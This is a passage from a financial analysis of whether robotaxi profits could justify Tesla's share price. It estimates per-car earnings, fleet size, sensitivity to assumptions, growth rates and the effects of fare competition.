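The formula leaves out the profits robotaxis make before year T. Counting them would lower the required profit. It also leaves out the cash Tesla needs to build the fleet before it earns fares. Five million cars at $30,000 each would cost $150 billion. If Tesla spent it all in the sixth year, the present value would be about $85 billion, which would raise the required profit by 8 or 9%. Tesla's current cash would pay for about 1.5 million of the cars.

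### What one robotaxi could earn

A profit of $30,000 per car looks too high at the fares analysts expect. The estimate below combines figures already given for Tesla and Waymo with several assumptions.

A robotaxi that drives as far as the average Waymo, 1,150 miles a week, covers about 60,000 miles a year. Waymo's cars drive about eight miles for each paid ride. If the ride itself averages five miles, passengers pay for five-eighths of the distance, or 37,500 miles a year. At Morgan Stanley's fare of $1.33 a mile, the car takes in about $49,900 a year.

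| Yearly figure for one robotaxi | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fares | $49,900 | 37,500 paid miles at $1.33 |
| The car | −$6,000 | $30,000, spread over five years |
| Electricity | −$2,400 | Four miles per kilowatt-hour, at 16 cents |
| Cleaning and inspection | −$2,300 | 15 minutes a day at $25 an hour |
| Remote staff | −$5,500 | 30 minutes a day at $30 an hour |
| Insurance | −$5,000 | Assumed |
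| Repairs and tyres | −$3,000 | Five cents a mile |
| Depots, payment fees and administration | −$5,000 | 10% of fares |
| Profit before tax | $20,700 | |
| Tax | −$5,200 | 25% |
| Profit after tax | $15,500 | |

Some of these costs are better supported than others. Tesla spent about $35,700 to make its average car in the second quarter, and the two-seat Cybercab should be cheaper to make. The tax rate comes from Tesla's accounts for the five quarters to June 2026, when it set aside $1.7 billion for tax on pre-tax profits of $6.8 billion. The insurance figure is mostly a guess. At September's rate of one reported crash every 167,000 miles, a car would have one about every 2.8 years, so $5,000 a year would cover an average of about $14,000 per crash. One serious injury could cost far more, but most reported crashes were minor.

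Tesla would need 5 million robotaxis to make a profit of $78 billion at $15,500 per car. The fleet would collect about $250 billion a year in fares. To make $30,000 per car after tax, Tesla would have to charge about $1.90 per paid mile.

The next table changes one part of the estimate at a time. The last two rows replace all the costs, first with Tesla's long-run target of $0.30 a mile and then with the fare and margin in Morgan Stanley's January 2025 model.

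| Change | Profit per car | Cars needed for $78 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $15,500 | 5.0 million |
| Remote staff spend 5 minutes a day on each car | $19,000 | 4.1 million |
| Remote staff spend an hour a day on each car | $11,400 | 6.8 million |
| The car lasts three years | $12,500 | 6.2 million |
| Passengers pay for 75% of miles | $22,200 | 3.5 million |
| Passengers pay for 50% of miles | $8,800 | 8.9 million |
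| All costs come to $0.30 a mile | $23,900 | 3.3 million |
| Morgan Stanley's fare and margin, January 2025 | $7,400 | 10.5 million |

Empty miles matter more than the life of the car, because an empty mile costs almost as much to drive as a paid one. Remote staff are also a problem beyond their cost, since giving each of 5 million cars half an hour of their time a day would take about 314,000 eight-hour shifts.

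Tesla could avoid buying the cars by using its customers', but it wouldn't need fewer of them. In 2019 it planned to keep 25 to 30% of the revenue from their trips. At 30%, it would receive about $15,000 from a car used as much as the one in the table. If it still paid for the remote staff, it would keep about $7,100 after tax and need 11 million such cars. That is more than all the vehicles Tesla had delivered by September 2026, and a car whose owner drives it to work can't carry paying passengers for as many hours as a Cybercab.

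Morgan Stanley's forecast provides a check on this method. The bank expects 5 million robotaxis in 2040, seven years later than the illustration requires. At a profit of $15,500 each, they would earn $78 billion, which would be worth about $510 billion today, or $144 a share, with the same r and M. The bank values robotaxis at $125 a share, so the estimate of profit per car is at least roughly right. The value also depends heavily on the date, since the same fleet would justify $1 trillion, about twice as much, if it arrived in 2033.

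### Which assumptions matter most

Some inputs to the formula are much more uncertain than others. The table shows the effect of changing each input while keeping the rest at the illustration's values.

| Input | Illustration | Range | Required profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value (V) | $1.3 trillion | $1.19 to $1.46 trillion | $69 to $90 billion |
| Existing businesses (B) | $0.3 trillion | $0.5 to $0.1 trillion | $62 to $94 billion |
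| Required return (r) | 10% | 8 to 12% | $69 to $88 billion |
| Years to maturity (T) | 7 | 5 to 10 | $64 to $104 billion |
| Robotaxis' share (s) | 1 | 0.4 to 1 | $31 to $78 billion |
| Price-earnings ratio (M) | 25 | 35 to 15 | $56 to $130 billion |
| Chance of success (p) | 1 | 1 to 0.25 | $78 to $312 billion |

The dispute over Tesla's share count is unimportant here. The lowest market value uses the basic count of 3,237 million shares. Tesla's *Form 10-Q* (2026) gives 3,756 million for April, which puts the market value at $1.38 trillion. The highest value, $1.64 trillion, comes from 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉股价上涨3.5% 创7月中旬以来新高* (2026). At the share price of $413.93 at the time, that implies about 3,960 million shares.

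Using the share price from a different date doesn't change the result much either. Tesla closed at exactly $400 on 27 November, during the merger talks, according to The News International's *Tesla stock hits major milestone amid SpaceX merger talks* (2026). At that price, the required profit would rise to about $87 billion. But part of the price was a bet on SpaceX's offer, which robotaxi profits don't have to justify, so the lower price after the talks ended is the better starting point.

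The chance of success, p, matters most. Nobody can measure it, and reasonable people could choose 25% or 75%. The choice also has to be consistent with the required return. Someone who requires 20% a year because robotaxis might fail would count that risk twice by also lowering p. A required return of 10% is closer to what investors want from an ordinary large company, so p then has to account for the risks specific to robotaxis.

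Robotaxis' share of the premium, s, is the next most important of these inputs, and it depends on what counts as robotaxi value. In Morgan Stanley's model, s is about 0.4 for robotaxis alone and about 0.8 with network services, which need the same self-driving software but bring in no fares. The rest of the premium is for humanoid robots.

In May, Piper Sandler valued all of Tesla except its Optimus robots at $400 a share. The stock traded at around $445 at the time, according to Guessing Headlights' *Is Tesla Giving Away Its Robot Business for Free?*, so investors were paying even less for the robots, about $45 a share.

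The required profit is proportional to s/p. The next table gives it for several combinations of s and p, along with the number of robotaxis needed to earn it at $15,500 each.

| Robotaxis' share (s) | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $78 billion; 5.0 million cars | $156 billion; 10.0 million | $312 billion; 20.1 million |
| 0.8 | $62 billion; 4.0 million | $125 billion; 8.0 million | $249 billion; 16.1 million |
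| 0.4 | $31 billion; 2.0 million | $62 billion; 4.0 million | $125 billion; 8.0 million |

The $78 billion profit requirement is less extreme than it looks, even though it assumes that robotaxis are certain to succeed and that Tesla's robots are worthless. Robotaxis would have to earn the same profit if an investor credited them with half of the premium and gave them a 50% chance of success. The requirement falls to $31 billion only if the investor is certain that robotaxis will succeed and also believes that robots and subscriptions are worth $600 billion today. Justifying the share price would then depend mostly on Optimus, which Tesla had not begun to sell.

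### Does it matter that the fleet is small?

Tesla's supporters object that investors can learn very little from a few hundred or a few thousand cars about a business that is supposed to grow exponentially. The arithmetic largely supports them. Going from 1,300 cars to 5 million takes about 12 doublings. If Tesla had started with ten times as many cars, it would still need between eight and nine.

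To reach 5 million robotaxis in seven years, Tesla would have to double its fleet about every seven months. Its registered fleet in Texas doubled about every six weeks between early September and mid-November. At that pace, Tesla would have 5 million robotaxis by the spring of 2028. Growth could slow to about a fifth of the autumn rate and still be fast enough to get there in seven years. Driverless mileage also grew quickly. 苏 reports that the total at the end of September was up about eightfold in one quarter.

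However, 12 doublings is a lot, and the early ones are the easiest because Tesla could build the cars for the first few in its existing factories. If each car lasts five years, a fleet of 5 million needs a million replacements a year. That is eight times Tesla's installed Cybercab capacity and more than half the number of cars it delivered in the past four quarters.

Waymo is the only American example of robotaxi growth at a larger scale. Its paid rides took about ten months to double to 500,000 a week. If Tesla's fleet doubled every ten months from now, it would reach 5 million in about ten years. By then investors would have waited three years longer, so the required profit would be $104 billion, and Tesla would need 6.7 million robotaxis to earn it. Tesla builds its own cars and may well expand faster than Waymo, but it would have to keep doing so for years after its fleet passed Waymo's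 present size.

Tesla would also need enough passengers. In July, its managers said they expected demand to far exceed supply, according to StatementDog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language account of the results call. That was believable when customers in Austin were waiting half an hour for one of a few dozen cars. Five million robotaxis would carry passengers about 190 billion miles a year, roughly 6% of the about 3 trillion miles that Americans drive. Existing taxi customers don't travel nearly that far. Many people would have to give up trips in their own cars, which they probably won't do unless robotaxis are cheap.

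The fleet's small size and fast growth are therefore both weak evidence about whether the share price is justified. Growth would be more useful evidence if it continued after Tesla had tens of thousands of cars and had to find riders for them in many cities at once.

### What happens if fares fall

Gary Black's argument that robotaxis will become a commodity is more damaging, because it affects the profit on every car. Most of a robotaxi's costs stay the same when its fare falls. If competition pushed the fare down by 20%, from $1.33 to about $1.06 a mile, the profit per car would drop from $15,500 to $8,800. Tesla would then need 8.9 million cars, instead of 5 million, to earn $78 billion.

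Lower fares would attract more passengers, but after a 20% cut, Tesla would need about 76% more paid miles to make the same total profit. That could happen if robotaxis became cheaper than owning a car, because the number of possible trips is so large. It is unlikely if the cut only moves passengers from Waymo to Tesla, because Waymo can cut its fares too.

Suppose fares kept falling until robotaxi companies earned only an ordinary return on their cars, say 10% a year on $30,000. The fare would be about $0.84 a mile, and each car would earn a profit of $3,000 a year. An investor who wants a 10% return would pay about $30,000 for that income, which is what the car cost. Each car would then be worth only what Tesla spent on it, so no number of robotaxis could justify the $1 trillion. Investors who pay the premium in the share price are betting that Tesla's cars will earn much more than an ordinary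 return for many years, even though other companies can enter the business.

Competition would also lower the price-earnings ratio. Investors pay 25 times profit for a company they expect to keep growing or to keep rivals out. If they valued a robotaxi business like a carmaker, at ten times profit, Tesla would need to earn $195 billion a year. At $8,800 in annual profit per car, that would take about 22 million robotaxis.

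Tesla's best reply is that its costs will be lower than its rivals'. If it met its target cost of $0.30 a mile and fares fell 20%, it would still make about $16,400 per car, slightly more than in the original estimate. Outsiders can't tell how large its advantage would be, because neither Tesla nor Waymo publishes its cost per mile.

Tesla may also have few competitors. State permits keep out companies that haven't proved their cars are safe, and a city might end up with two or three services that have little reason to compete on price. California's rules now protect Waymo from Tesla, and would protect Tesla from later entrants if it got its own permits.

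In May 2026 Tesla charged about half as much as Waymo in Austin. Low fares are a normal way to win customers in a new market, but they show that at least one company is willing to compete on price. According to StatementDog, Tesla said in July that it had no plans for now to offer its cars through other companies' apps. This avoids commissions, but Tesla has to fill every car from its own app, while Waymo's cars in Austin get their passengers from Uber. That costs Tesla little while passengers are waiting for cars, but if millions of cars were waiting for passengers, Tesla might have to cut fares further to keep them busy.
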